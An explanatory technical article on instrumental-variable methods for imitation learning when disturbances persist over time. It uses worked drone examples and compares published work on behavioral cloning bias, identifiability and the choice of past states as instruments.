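# Instrumental variable methods for imitation learning when noise persists over time

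## Why does copying an expert fail when a disturbance persists?

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a computer learns to control something (a car, a drone, a price) from recordings of an expert. Instrumental variable regression is a technique from econometrics for estimating how one quantity affects another when something missing from the data influences both. Instrumental variable methods for imitation learning apply that technique to recordings in which a lasting disturbance, such as a steady wind or sticky brakes, has pushed the expert's actions away from what the expert intended.

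A *state* describes the situation at one time step, such as a drone's position. An *action* is what the controller does in that state, such as changing the drone's heading. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a *demonstration* is a recorded run of states and actions from an expert who follows a good policy. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioral cloning* (BC), which uses ordinary regression to predict the expert's actions from the states. The fitted rule becomes the imitator's policy.

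Cloning can fail when the table leaves out a *confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influences both the input and the output of a regression. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that cloning can match the expert's performance when there are no unobserved confounders, but has no such guarantee otherwise. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) note that most imitation methods assume there are no confounders, although real systems rarely satisfy this assumption because of wind, friction and changing payloads.

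Wind affects what the drone does. Because the wind lasts longer than one step, it also affects the recorded states.

### How one shock reaches both the state and the action

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, wrote down the model that later work extends. The recorded action is the sum of an intended action, which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ prescribes in the current state, and a disturbance made of two shocks:

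$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$$

The shocks have mean zero and are independent of one another, but each one affects both the action at its own step and the action at the next. Neighbouring disturbances therefore share a shock, which makes them statistically dependent. Noise with this dependence is called *temporally correlated noise* (TCN).

The shock $u_{t-1}$ changes the expert's action $a_{t-1}$. The next state is $s_t = \mathcal{T}(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, where the function $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the dynamics, which turn a state and an action into the next state. Since $s_t$ depends on the action the expert took, not the one the expert intended, it also depends on the shock. At step $t$ the same shock also changes $a_t$ directly, so a regression of $a_t$ on $s_t$ attributes some of the shock's effect to the state.

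Swamy and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter pilot trying to fly straight on a windy day. A gust pushes the craft left of its line, then keeps blowing and pushes it further left. The flight data repeatedly show the craft left of its line and heading further left, so a clone trained on them will reproduce some of this drift. Wind also pushes the clone when it flies, so it strays further than the pilot did.

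They list three more cases. A seller chooses a profit margin based on demand, but the recorded price also includes the cost of raw materials, which can stay high for several periods and reduce the demand the seller sees next. In intensive care, a physician plans treatment based on the symptoms on the chart, but a second condition such as a fever can change whether the patient gets it. In shared autonomy, where software helps a human operator, the record contains the executed command, which combines what the operator wanted with what the software added. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, add the case of a driver who is tired or looking at a phone, which can last through several encounters in traffic.

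### A worked example in one dimension

The damage is easy to compute in a system small enough for pencil and paper. The system below is invented for illustration, and its numbers are arithmetic, not anyone's experimental result. Let $s_t$ be a drone's sideways distance from its line, and let

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1},$$

with independent shocks of variance 1. The expert intends to remove half of the distance at every step. The number that multiplies the state, −0.5, is the policy's *gain*.

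Substituting the action into the dynamics gives $s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$. The state $s_t$ contains $u_{t-1}$ with weight one but does not contain $u_t$, so its covariance with the disturbance $u_t + u_{t-1}$ is 1. The variance of the state converges to the solution of $V = 0.25V + 2 + 1$, where $0.25V$ is carried over from the previous state, 2 is the variance of the disturbance, and the last 1 is the covariance multiplied by $2 \times 0.5$. This gives $V = 4$.

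The regression slope is the covariance of action and state divided by the variance of the state, which here is $(-0.5 \times 4 + 1)/4 = -0.25$. Cloning therefore finds half of the true gain of −0.5, and more demonstrations only bring the estimate closer to −0.25. If the shocks are Gaussian, a neural network does no better than a straight line, because the average recorded action at each state is exactly $-0.25\,s_t$.

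When deployed under the same noise, the clone produces $s_{t+1} = 0.75\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$. The state variance solves $V = 0.5625V + 2 + 1.5$, which gives 8, twice the expert's. The wind now affects the state twice, directly when it blows and again through the clone's weak corrections.

In this system, the fitted gain is $-k/2$ for any stable gain $-k$, regardless of shock size, because weaker shocks shrink the covariance and the variance of the state in the same proportion. A clone trained on flights of the first clone would have a gain of −0.125 and a variance of 16. Moving the state from an unrelated source reduces the bias. If independent bumps of variance 3 also jolt the drone's position, the state variance in the demonstrations rises to 8 and the fitted gain improves to −0.375.

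The usual check, prediction error on held-out demonstrations, would not reveal the mistake either. The expert's true policy has an average squared error of 2, because its output differs from the recorded action by the whole disturbance. The clone's error is 1.75, so selecting the policy with the lower error would favor the clone, even though it flies worse.

### Which disturbances do harm

A noisy record need not mislead a clone at all. Suppose that the noise sits only in the log: a faulty recorder adds $u_t + u_{t-1}$ to each action it writes down, while the drone flies as intended and its position varies for other reasons. The log is then wrong, and wrong in the same direction for several steps, but the errors never touch the state. Noise in the output of a regression that is unrelated to the input makes the slope less precise without moving it, so the clone still converges on −0.5. (This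 holds for a policy that takes only the state as input. If past recorded actions are inputs too, the errors in $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$ have a shock in common and the bias returns.)

Errors in the recorded *state* have a different effect. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) finds that cloning can converge on a systematically biased policy when the imitator has only noisy measurements of part of what the expert responded to. The same effect occurs in ordinary regression. If the error variance of the drone's position sensor equaled the variance of the position, the fitted gain would again shrink to −0.25, even without wind.

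Now suppose the noise acts on the real drone but lasts only one step. A fresh shock of variance 2 at each step replaces the two shocks, so the disturbance is as large as before. The shock at step $t$ moves the drone but is gone by step $t+1$, so the state, whose variance is now about 2.67, has zero covariance with the current disturbance, and cloning gives −0.5. This kind of noise even helps somewhat, because it pushes the expert into states from which the imitator can learn how to return.

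A disturbance is harmful only if it affects the state and is still present when the next action is taken. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe the noise in the 2022 model of Swamy and colleagues as affecting the recorded demonstrations but not the dynamics. This is right only in the sense that no shock enters the next state directly. In the model's equations, every shock reaches the next state through the action, and without that route there would be nothing to correct. In their own framework, Shao and colleagues let the noise act on real actions and treat noise in the recording as a special case.

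### What the expert would do if placed in the state

The imitator needs to recover the expert's intended action, but the data give the average recorded action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains this kind of gap with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who looks up the days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes also learns about the season, because the season affects how long the sprinkler runs. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the season no longer affects the run time. Statisticians write setting a variable in this way as $do(\cdot)$.

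Cloning estimates $E[a \mid s]$, the average action among the moments at which the expert happened to be in state $s$. The target is $E[a \mid do(s)]$, the average action if someone placed the expert in $s$. In the one-dimensional example, take the moments at which the drone was 2 metres to the right. It got there partly because the wind was blowing right, and some of that wind is still blowing, so the average recorded action is −0.5. Put the drone at 2 metres by hand and its position carries no news of the wind. The expected disturbance is zero and the average action is −1, which is what the expert intends there. In general

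$$E[a_t \mid s_t] = \pi_E(s_t) + E[u_t + u_{t-1} \mid s_t],$$

and the last term, here $0.25\,s_t$, is the bias. Shao and colleagues derive the same decomposition for policies that respond to the whole history of a run, with the history in place of the state.

Another option is to ask the expert. In DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts and the expert labels the states it visits with the action the expert would have chosen. The wind does not alter these labels. An expert labelling a position 2 metres to the right will say −1, and as Swamy and colleagues point out, the average of such labels is $E[a \mid do(s)]$. But often only the recordings exist, and even an available pilot may find it hard to name the right control for a craft that someone else is flying. With an instrument, a variable that helps to predict the state but is unrelated to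 the confounder, the learner may be able to recover the same labels from the recordings alone.

The expert never managed to execute the intended policy, which raises the question of whether an imitator should learn it. Swamy and colleagues assume for their guarantees that noise with the same distribution will disturb the imitator too. Under that assumption, the intended policy reproduces the expert's results (a state variance of 4 in the example), but the clone does not. If the noise distribution changes, there is no simple guarantee that the imitator will match the demonstrations, and it may do better or worse than the expert did. In the example, the intended policy still looks better than the clone when there is no wind. Starting 8 metres out, it brings the drone to 4, 2 and then 1, while the clone brings it to 6, 4.5 and then about 3.4.

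### The dispute over repeated actions

Long before the TCN model existed, people who trained driving policies by imitation had noticed that the policies tended to keep repeating an action. For example, a car that had begun to brake would continue braking. Researchers disagree about whether confounding causes this.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking so well that a cloned policy may brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian. They identified the previous state and action as the confounder because these influence everything in the current state, including nuisance variables. They therefore aimed to learn how the action responds to an intervention on the state.

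De Haan and his co-authors tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs in simulations of the MountainCar and Hopper control problems and three Atari games. The policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed outright. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower. De Haan and his co-authors also cite an experiment by Wang and others on driving in a video game. The policy that received the car's past positions had a better validation score than the one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

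Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agreed that these failures occur but argued that confounding does not cause them, because the supposed confounder is fully observed. If the learner's inputs contain everything that influenced the expert, then $P(a \mid do(s))$ and $P(a \mid s)$ are the same, and cloning recovers the expert's policy given unlimited data that cover all the states. They attributed the failures to *covariate shift*, a difference between the states in the training data and the states that the learner's own actions produce. A small error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next error is larger. If the policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step, the total error over $T$ steps can grow like $T^2\epsilon$, whereas querying the expert along the way can keep it to the order of $T\epsilon$. Inputs that reveal the last action make the problem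 worse because a mistake then directly affects the next decision.

They also repeated some of the experiments in which cloning had done badly, using stronger optimization and different model classes, and reported reasonable results. Across seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert runs for each, plain cloning nearly always came within the expert's margin of error.

Spencer and his co-authors seem to be right on the narrow question. In the dashboard example, the camera sees the pedestrian, and the moments when a driver starts or stops braking are enough to separate the pedestrian's influence from the light's. Such moments are a small part of any drive, though, so the requirement of unlimited data is a heavy one. The problem De Haan's side raises is real in practice, but more of the right data would solve it.

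TCN is different. Spencer and colleagues say that with a truly unobserved confounder, performance stays poor even in the limit of infinite data. Their remedy, which reweights the demonstrations toward the states that the learner visits, would not help either, at least in the one-dimensional example with Gaussian shocks. Reweighting changes how much each state counts, but the average recorded action in each state remains $-0.25\,s_t$.

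The two faults can produce the same symptoms. Suppose the clone in the example also receives the previous action as an input. The expert's policy doesn't depend on that action, but the action contains $u_{t-1}$, so the regression gives it weight and returns roughly $-0.36\,s_t + 0.43\,a_{t-1}$. The clone now adds 43 per cent of its previous action to each new one. Its squared prediction error falls from 1.75 to 1.43, but its state variance in flight rises from 8 to 9.8. De Haan et al. described the same symptoms, in which more information leads to a better fit and worse flying, and here they come from an undisputed confounder. The two faults differ in whether the error goes away as the data grow.

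Removing the previous action from the policy's inputs may not fix the problem under either diagnosis. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which presents a drone controller, reports a policy that copied its last velocity command. When the developers removed that command from the inputs, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

Swamy and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2021 reply, agree that the 2019 examples contain no confounder, and offer TCN as a setting that does. In more recent work, however, Shao and colleagues hold that one can model the spurious correlation in those examples as a hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) applies this to the brake light by treating a hazard on the road as the noise that makes the driver brake and turns on the light. This example fits the framework of Shao and colleagues only loosely,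 because their noise is hidden from the expert too, and a driver who brakes for a hazard has seen it. If the camera also sees the hazard, it is an ordinary part of the state, but if the camera misses it, the record lacks something the expert knew, which is a separate problem. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, Swamy (2022) attributes repeated actions in that last situation to covariate shift, so he does not regard TCN as the only cause of repeated actions.

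Persistent noise may explain some of the trouble with real driving policies, but how much is unknown. Swamy and colleagues call it a plausible explanation of the reported problems, but in their experiments they added the noise to a simulated expert themselves.

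## What is an instrument, and what must it satisfy?

In the 1920s the economist Philip Wright studied how tariffs affect the markets for butter and vegetable oils. He needed to know how much less butter people buy when its price goes up. Regressing sales on price does not give this number. Price and sales rise together when people develop a taste for butter, but the price rises and sales fall when drought ruins the pastures. The fitted slope mixes the two patterns and may not describe how either buyers or sellers respond to price.

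Wright's solution, in an appendix to his 1928 book, was to use only those price changes whose cause has nothing to do with the buyers' tastes. Suppose that in drought years butter costs 10 per cent more than usual and sales are 5 per cent lower. If drought affects the cows but not the appetite for butter, the higher price must account for the whole fall in sales, so buyers cut their purchases by half a per cent for each per cent on the price. Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2025), in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*, credit Wright with methods that use weather in this way. The weather is the instrument. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented IV Regression?*, call the appendix the earliest known solution to the problem of estimating coefficients in simultaneous equations. (Some people have attributed it to Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist,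 but a statistical analysis of the writing style points to the father.)

In imitation learning, the state corresponds to the price, the recorded action to sales, and the persistent wind to the changing taste for butter. The imitator needs something that moves the state for reasons unrelated to the wind.

### Three conditions and a ratio

For a regression with input $X$, output $Y$ and confounder $U$, Swamy and colleagues require an instrument $Z$ to satisfy three conditions. $Z$ must be independent of $U$ (*independence*). It must affect $Y$ only through $X$, so that it carries no further information about $Y$ once $X$ and $U$ are known (*exclusion*). And $X$ must depend on $Z$ (*relevance*).

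The one-dimensional example has a suitable candidate for an instrument. When independent bumps of variance 3 jolted the drone's position, cloning gave a gain of −0.375 instead of the true −0.5. Suppose the log also contains the size $b_t$ of every bump, where $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + b_t$. Let $Z$ be the latest bump $b_{t-1}$, $X$ the position $s_t$, $Y$ the recorded action $a_t$, and $U$ the disturbance $u_t + u_{t-1}$. All four have mean zero.

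If the policy is linear, then $Y = \beta X + U$. Multiplying by $Z$ and averaging gives

$$E[ZY] = \beta\,E[ZX] + E[ZU].$$

Independence makes the last term zero, so

$$\beta = \frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]}.$$

The bump enters the position with weight one, so $E[ZX] = 3$. The expert removes half of the resulting distance, so $E[ZY] = -1.5$, and the ratio $E[ZY]/E[ZX]$ is −0.5. The wind is as strong as before, but it drops out of the calculation because it is uncorrelated with the bumps.

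When the conditions fail, the ratio converges to something else. If $Z$ also has a direct effect $\delta$ on $Y$, the same steps give

$$\frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]} = \beta + \frac{E[ZU] + \delta\,E[Z^2]}{E[ZX]}.$$

Suppose gusts cause some of the bumps, so that each bump has a covariance of 1 with the shock of the same step. Independence then fails. $E[ZU]$ is 1 and $E[ZX]$ rises to 4, so the ratio is −0.25. Cloning on the same data would give about −0.33. An invalid instrument can therefore give a worse estimate than using no instrument.

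Exclusion fails if the pilot feels the jolt and steers against it, say by 0.2 times its size, in addition to correcting the position. The ratio is then −0.7 because it includes this reflex as well as the response to position. An imitator that applies this ratio to position will overcorrect whenever the drone has drifted without a jolt.

If a damper absorbs the bumps before they move the drone, relevance fails and both averages are zero. On real data, the estimate is then one sampling error divided by another. If the instrument is barely relevant, the small $E[ZX]$ in the denominator magnifies the bias from even a slight violation of the other two conditions.

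The ratio requires $Z$ and $X$ to be correlated, which is a slightly stronger condition than relevance. If large bumps in either direction always pushed the drone to the right, the bump and the position would be dependent, but their covariance could be zero. The squared size of the bump would still work as an instrument.

*Two-stage least squares* (2SLS) reaches the same number by another route. The first stage regresses $X$ on $Z$ and keeps the prediction $\hat X = \alpha Z$, where $\alpha = E[ZX]/E[Z^2]$. The second stage regresses $Y$ on $\hat X$, which gives

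$$\frac{E[\hat X Y]}{E[\hat X^2]} = \frac{\alpha\,E[ZY]}{\alpha^2\,E[Z^2]} = \frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]}.$$

The predicted position contains only the part that the bumps explain, so the wind no longer confounds an ordinary regression on it. With one instrument and one input, the two regressions give the same estimate as the ratio. They become useful when there are several of each, because the first regression stage then combines the instruments into one prediction for each input.

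### Policies that are not straight lines

Most policies are not linear. Let $Y = h(X) + U$, where $h$ can be any function and $U$ has mean zero. In the imitation problem $h$ is the expert's policy. Since $Z$ is independent of $U$, knowing $Z$ does not change the mean of $U$, so $E[U \mid Z = z] = 0$. Replacing $U$ by $Y - h(X)$ gives

$$E[Y - h(X) \mid Z = z] = 0 \quad \text{for every } z.$$

This is the *conditional moment restriction* (CMR). Individual errors may be large and may depend on the state, but they must average to zero across all time steps with the same instrument value. Without relevance, the restriction would be the same equation at every $z$ and would determine only the overall average of $h$.

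Assuming that the noise has mean zero is a convention, and it can make the imitator less accurate than the expert. Shao and colleagues point out that the policy can absorb any constant part of the noise. A wind that pushes the drone 0.3 metres to the right at every step, on average, produces the same data as an expert who intends to go 0.3 metres further right. If an imitator learns this and then flies in the same wind, it steers 0.3 metres further right at each step and the wind pushes it another 0.3 metres on average. In the example it would hover 1.2 metres off the line on average, compared with 0.6 for the expert.

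2SLS does not carry over directly to nonlinear functions. Suppose that for some value of the instrument the drone is equally likely to be at 1 metre or at 3 metres, and that $h(x) = x^2$. The average of $h$ is 5, but $h$ of the average position is 4. As Swamy and colleagues note, a two-stage method must therefore learn the whole distribution of $X$ for each $z$, not just its mean.

With finite data no candidate $\hat h$ will satisfy the restriction perfectly, so one needs a measure of how far off it is. The *projected error* (PRMSE, for projected root mean squared error) averages the candidate's error at each value of the instrument and then takes the root mean square of those averages:

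$$\text{PRMSE}(\hat h) = \sqrt{E_Z\!\left[\,E[Y - \hat h(X) \mid Z]^2\,\right]}.$$

In the example with bumps, the projected error is zero for the expert's true policy and about 0.22 for the clone. Ordinary squared error would again favor the clone. The projected error can still understate how wrong a policy is, by an amount that depends on the strength of the instrument.

### When several policies pass

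The correct policy has zero projected error, but other policies may too. If $h$ and $h'$ both satisfy the restriction, their difference $g = h - h'$ satisfies $E[g(X) \mid Z = z] = 0$ for every $z$. The solution is unique only if $g = 0$ is the only function with this property. Econometricians call this condition *completeness* and usually cite a 2003 article by Newey and Powell for its role in nonlinear problems.

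A small case shows how it can fail. Let the drone have only three positions, left of the line, on it and right of it, coded −1, 0 and 1. The expert intends the actions 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The instrument is a tug on a tether, either to the left or to the right, with these effects on the position:

| Tug | Left of the line | On the line | Right of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the left | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
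| To the right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three conditions hold, but the instrument takes only two values, which gives two equations for three unknown actions. Adding any multiple of $(1, -3, 1)$ to the policy changes neither average. Adding half of this vector makes the actions 1, −1.5 and 0. The new policy pushes the drone off its line whenever the drone is on it and does nothing when the drone is too far right, yet its projected error is zero. More flights would not help, because the two policies have the same average action at each value of the instrument.

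A third kind of tug would rule out the false policy if it led to the three positions with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because that policy would then miss the average action by half a unit. A third tug with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 would not help, since these are the averages of the probabilities for the other two tugs. So the instrument needs at least as many values as the state, and an added value helps only if its state probabilities are not a weighted sum of those for the existing values.

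The alternative is to restrict the policy. If the imitator considers only straight lines, the vector $(1, -3, 1)$ is not available, and two kinds of tug are enough. The linear ratio needed only a nonzero covariance for the same reason. When the state is continuous and $h$ is unrestricted, completeness involves infinitely many unknowns and is hard to picture. But if the instrument and the state are jointly Gaussian, as in the example with Gaussian bumps and shocks, any nonzero correlation is enough.

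### What additive noise contributes

The derivation of the restriction also relied on the noise being *added* to the intended action. If the noise enters in another way, an instrument can meet all three conditions and still give the wrong answer.

Suppose that a worn actuator delivers 40 per cent of the drone's intended correction on half of the flights and 160 per cent on the other half. The expert's intended gain of −0.5 becomes −0.2 on the first half and −0.8 on the second, which still averages −0.5. A one-metre tug leaves the drone 3 metres out on the 40 per cent flights and 1 metre out on the others. The instrument is independent of the wear, acts only through the position and moves it strongly, but the ratio is $(0.5 \times 3 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 1 \times (-0.8))/2 = -0.35$ instead of −0.5. The ratio gives the 40 per cent flights three times the weight because the tug moves the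 drone three times as far on them.

Without additivity or some substitute for it, the data generally give only a range, and both Swamy and colleagues and Shao and colleagues cite work by Balke and Pearl from the 1990s on such bounds. The simplest bounds can be illustrated with drivers who either brake or do not, near an obstacle or far from one, with a randomly assigned route as the instrument. On route A, drivers are near an obstacle 80 per cent of the time, and they are both near one and braking 60 per cent of the time. The data don't show what they would have done near an obstacle in the remaining 20 per cent, so the probability of braking if someone placed a driver near an obstacle lies between 0.6 and 0.8. On route B, drivers are near an obstacle 50 per cent of the time, and both near one and braking 20 per cent of the time, which gives a range of 0.2 to 0.7. Because the assignment is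 random, the true value is the same on both routes and must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. This range may be enough for some purposes, but it does not determine a single policy.

### Criteria that assume only a diagram

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, assume no functional forms and start instead from a diagram of which variables influence which. They call the expert's performance *imitable* if the recorded data determine a policy that earns the expert's distribution of rewards in every model that fits the diagram. They prove that this holds if and only if the imitator's inputs include a set of variables that, when held fixed, makes action and reward independent in the diagram with the arrows out of the action removed. The imitator then clones the expert's action using only those variables.

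In their main example, a drone films traffic from above but cannot see the tail light of the car in front, which the driver responds to. In a version where every variable is 0 or 1, the expert always earns a reward of 1 and a perfect clone earns 0.5 on average. Giving the imitator more inputs can also make it worse. In a simulation based on highway recordings, an imitator that used only the front car's velocity came within 0.002 of the expert's reward distribution, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability. One that also used the braking of a car alongside was off by 0.29. The weather influenced both that braking and the reward, so using the braking as an input created a link between action and reward that was not there before.

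Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the criterion to a sequence of actions. They work backwards from the last action, replacing the expert's decision with the imitator's at each step. They show that checking the actions against the original diagram is not enough by constructing a two-step case that passes an older sequential test, but in which no imitator can score above 0.5 while the expert scores 1. Tagor and colleagues report that the adjustment becomes impractical in continuous control tasks with long horizons and many dimensions.

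These criteria are strict because they must hold for every function that the diagram allows. The counterexamples rely on exclusive-or, a function that returns 1 when its two inputs differ, so one hidden bit can reverse the effect of an action. Wind that only adds to the action cannot reverse its effect. The framework of Shao and colleagues also allows the wind to push the drone directly as well as disturb its action. The wind then links the action to the next position by a path that no recorded variable blocks, so the graphical criterion rules out imitation. But the recorded bumps are still independent of the wind, and with additive noise the ratio still gives −0.5. Swamy and colleagues argue that they can identify the policy in their own setting without meeting the graphical condition, because the noise is additive.

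The two approaches also have different goals, a difference missing from this argument. In the original example without bumps, the wind affects the state only through the action. Suppose an imitator flies there in still air and draws each action at random from those recorded at its current state, which have mean $-0.25\,s_t$ and variance 1.75. Its state variance solves $V = 0.5625V + 1.75$, which gives 4, the same as the expert's. This is a success by the graphical standard, and the case meets the criterion. But the imitator matches the expert by reproducing the effects of the wind, while the intended policy would have brought the variance down to zero in still air. If the wind still blows, the imitator chooses only the intended action. The criterion then doesn't apply, because it requires that action to be recorded and the log does not contain it.

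Information other than additivity can also supplement the diagram. Zhang and colleagues describe a case that fails their criterion, but where the probabilities in the data show that always taking the same action earns the reward 82 per cent of the time, as often as the expert does. This result relies on what they call an "imitation instrument", which consists of an observed stand-in for the reward and a restricted class of policies. It has little in common with Wright's instrument, the weather.

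In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the full range of possibilities consistent with the data instead of a single answer. Shao and colleagues cite them for the result that exact imitation under unobserved confounding is impossible without additional assumptions. In their abstract, however, Ruan and colleagues promise two algorithms whose policies are "guaranteed to achieve expert performance". These claims may both be true, because a policy can match the expert's performance without copying the expert. Shao and colleagues say they make stronger assumptions, namely that the noise is additive and becomes independent after a known number of steps. This gives them a single policy where Ruan and colleagues have a range.

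### Is the noise additive in practice?

To defend the assumption, Shao and colleagues argue that wind and vibration shift the position of a drone or an aircraft additively, and that costs measured in money add up. They also stress that the assumption restricts only the equation for the action, so the noise may affect the state in any way.

The cost example is convincing, because if the price is the intended margin plus the cost of materials, the noise is additive by definition. The wind example is weaker than it looks, because the argument is about the drone's position, while the assumption is about its action. A gust that adds two degrees to the heading satisfies the assumption, but a control surface that has already reached its limit doesn't, since nothing more can be added to it.

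They concede that their method does not suit every application, "especially in the healthcare domain", where the confounding is typically nonlinear. A physician, one of Swamy and colleagues' examples of correlated noise, shows the problem. If the record codes treatment as 1 and no treatment as 0, a fever that makes the physician treat a patient they had not meant to treat adds 1 to the intended action. If the physician already meant to treat the patient, the same fever would have to produce a 2, which is not a possible value.

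## Why can a past state be an instrument, and how far back must it lie?

The bumps in the earlier example worked as an instrument because someone had logged them. Few recordings include such a log, but every recording includes the drone's earlier positions. Swamy and colleagues therefore use the previous state, $s_{t-1}$, as the instrument for the current one.

### Checking the previous state

Whether this works depends on which shocks have reached which variable by the time the expert acts. With the two-shock disturbance, the list is short:

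| Variable | Shocks it contains |
|---|---|
| Previous state $s_{t-1}$ | $u_{t-2}$, $u_{t-3}$ and earlier |
| Current state $s_t$ | $u_{t-1}$, $u_{t-2}$ and earlier |
| Disturbance in the current action | $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ |

Independence holds because the previous state and the current disturbance share no shock. Exclusion holds because the recorded action is $\pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$, so the current state and the disturbance fully determine it, and the drone's earlier position has no further effect on it. Relevance holds because the expert removes only half the distance at each step, so a drone that was far to the right is usually still to the right one step later.

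In the one-dimensional example, the state variance is 4. The covariance of successive states is $0.5 \times 4$, for the distance that the expert leaves uncorrected, plus 1 for the shock $u_{t-2}$, which is in $s_{t-1}$ and also disturbs the action that leads to $s_t$. That makes 3. The covariance of the previous state with the recorded action is $-0.5 \times 3 = -1.5$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{E[s_{t-1}a_t]}{E[s_{t-1}s_t]} = \frac{-1.5}{3} = -0.5,$$

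which is the true gain. Cloning on the same data gave −0.25.

Over all the moments when the drone was 4 metres to the right one step earlier, its current position averages 3 metres to the right and the recorded action averages −1.5. Wind still affects its current position, but the two shocks that disturb the current action average to zero over these moments, so −1.5 is the action the expert intends at 3 metres.

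The expert's correction alone would have brought the drone from 4 metres to 2, not 3. The extra metre comes from $u_{t-2}$, which helped push the drone out to 4 metres and was still blowing when the drone left that position. So $u_{t-2}$ confounds the instrument and the state. This does no harm, because an instrument only has to predict the state and need not explain their whole association.

Swamy remarks that econometricians often have to argue at length for an instrument, whereas here "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free". A later shock cannot change an earlier state, but an earlier shock can still affect the current action. The previous action $a_{t-1}$ is also in the past, but it contains $u_{t-1}$, which disturbs the current action too. If $a_{t-1}$ is used as the instrument in the example, its covariance is 1 with the state and 0.5 with the current action, so the estimated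 gain is +0.5. An imitator with that gain would push the drone away from its line.

### Earlier uses of the past as an instrument

The idea came to imitation learning from neighbouring fields. Swamy and colleagues cite three earlier works that considered past states as instruments. Two of them, Bradtke and Barto (1996) and Chen and others (2021), are on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Bradtke and Barto's program uses regression to estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. The reward at one step should equal the value of the current state minus the average value of the next, apart from a discount for delay. But the data include only the next state that occurred, and the chance variation in that state also enters the regression's error. The current state was fixed before that variation arose, so it can serve as the instrument.

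Hefny, Downey and Gordon, in *Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning* (2015), wanted to use a series of noisy observations to predict how a system evolves. They regress a slightly longer window of future observations on a shorter one. The windows overlap and so share noise, which biases ordinary regression. They therefore use features of the observations before the windows as the instrument. An ordinary learning algorithm first predicts each window from these features, and a second regression relates the two predictions.

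In both kinds of problem, the duration of the noise is known in advance. It is either one transition or a window whose length the designer chose. An imitator doesn't know how long noise from the wind will last.

### Counting the steps

Suppose each shock lasts for $m$ actions instead of two, so that the disturbance at step $t$ is $u_t + u_{t-1} + \dots + u_{t-m+1}$. The state $s_{t-j}$ contains shocks up to $u_{t-j-1}$. It shares none of them with the current disturbance when $j$ is at least $m-1$, so the nearest valid instrument is $s_{t-m+1}$. With three shocks of variance 1 in the example, cloning gives a gain of about −0.16, using the previous state as the instrument gives about −0.34, and using the state two steps back gives −0.5.

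Anyone who compares the literature on this point will find three ways of counting:

| Source | Symbol | What the symbol counts | Value in the two-shock model | Instrument at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | $H$ | Earlier shocks still present in the action | 1 | $s_{t-1}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues | $\tau$ | The same, according to their equation | 1 | $s_{t-1}$ |
| Shao and colleagues | $k$ | Steps until two disturbances are independent | 2 | $s_{t-2}$, with the history before it |

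Zeng and colleagues, who propose C2L, write that their model reduces to the 2022 one when $\tau = 2$. This conflicts with their equation, which adds up $\tau + 1$ shocks and so requires $\tau = 1$. They also use the labels "2-TCN" and "3-TCN", where the number is $m$, the count of affected actions. A reader who took $\tau = 2$ from the text would use $s_{t-2}$, which is a valid instrument but less closely related to the current state than necessary.

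Shao and colleagues' DML-IL algorithm goes back one step further than the 2022 model requires because their framework also covers noise that reaches the state without passing through the expert's action. In their simulation of airline ticket pricing, the state is the current profit and the action is the ticket price. An unrecorded operating cost reduces the profit and raises the price at the same step. A past state therefore contains the disturbance from its own step as well as those from earlier steps.

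The drone example can show the effect. Let the wind at each step also move the drone directly, just before the expert reads its position:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + v_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,s_t + v_t, \qquad v_t = u_t + u_{t-1}.$$

Now $s_{t-1}$ contains $v_{t-1}$, which includes the shock $u_{t-1}$ that is still present in $a_t$. Using $s_{t-1}$ as the instrument therefore gives a gain of about −0.41, which is closer than cloning's −0.25 to the correct value of −0.5 but still wrong. Using $s_{t-2}$ gives −0.5. The required lag depends on whether the disturbance is already in the state when the expert acts. If the wind moves the drone directly but only from the next reading on, the extra lag is unnecessary.

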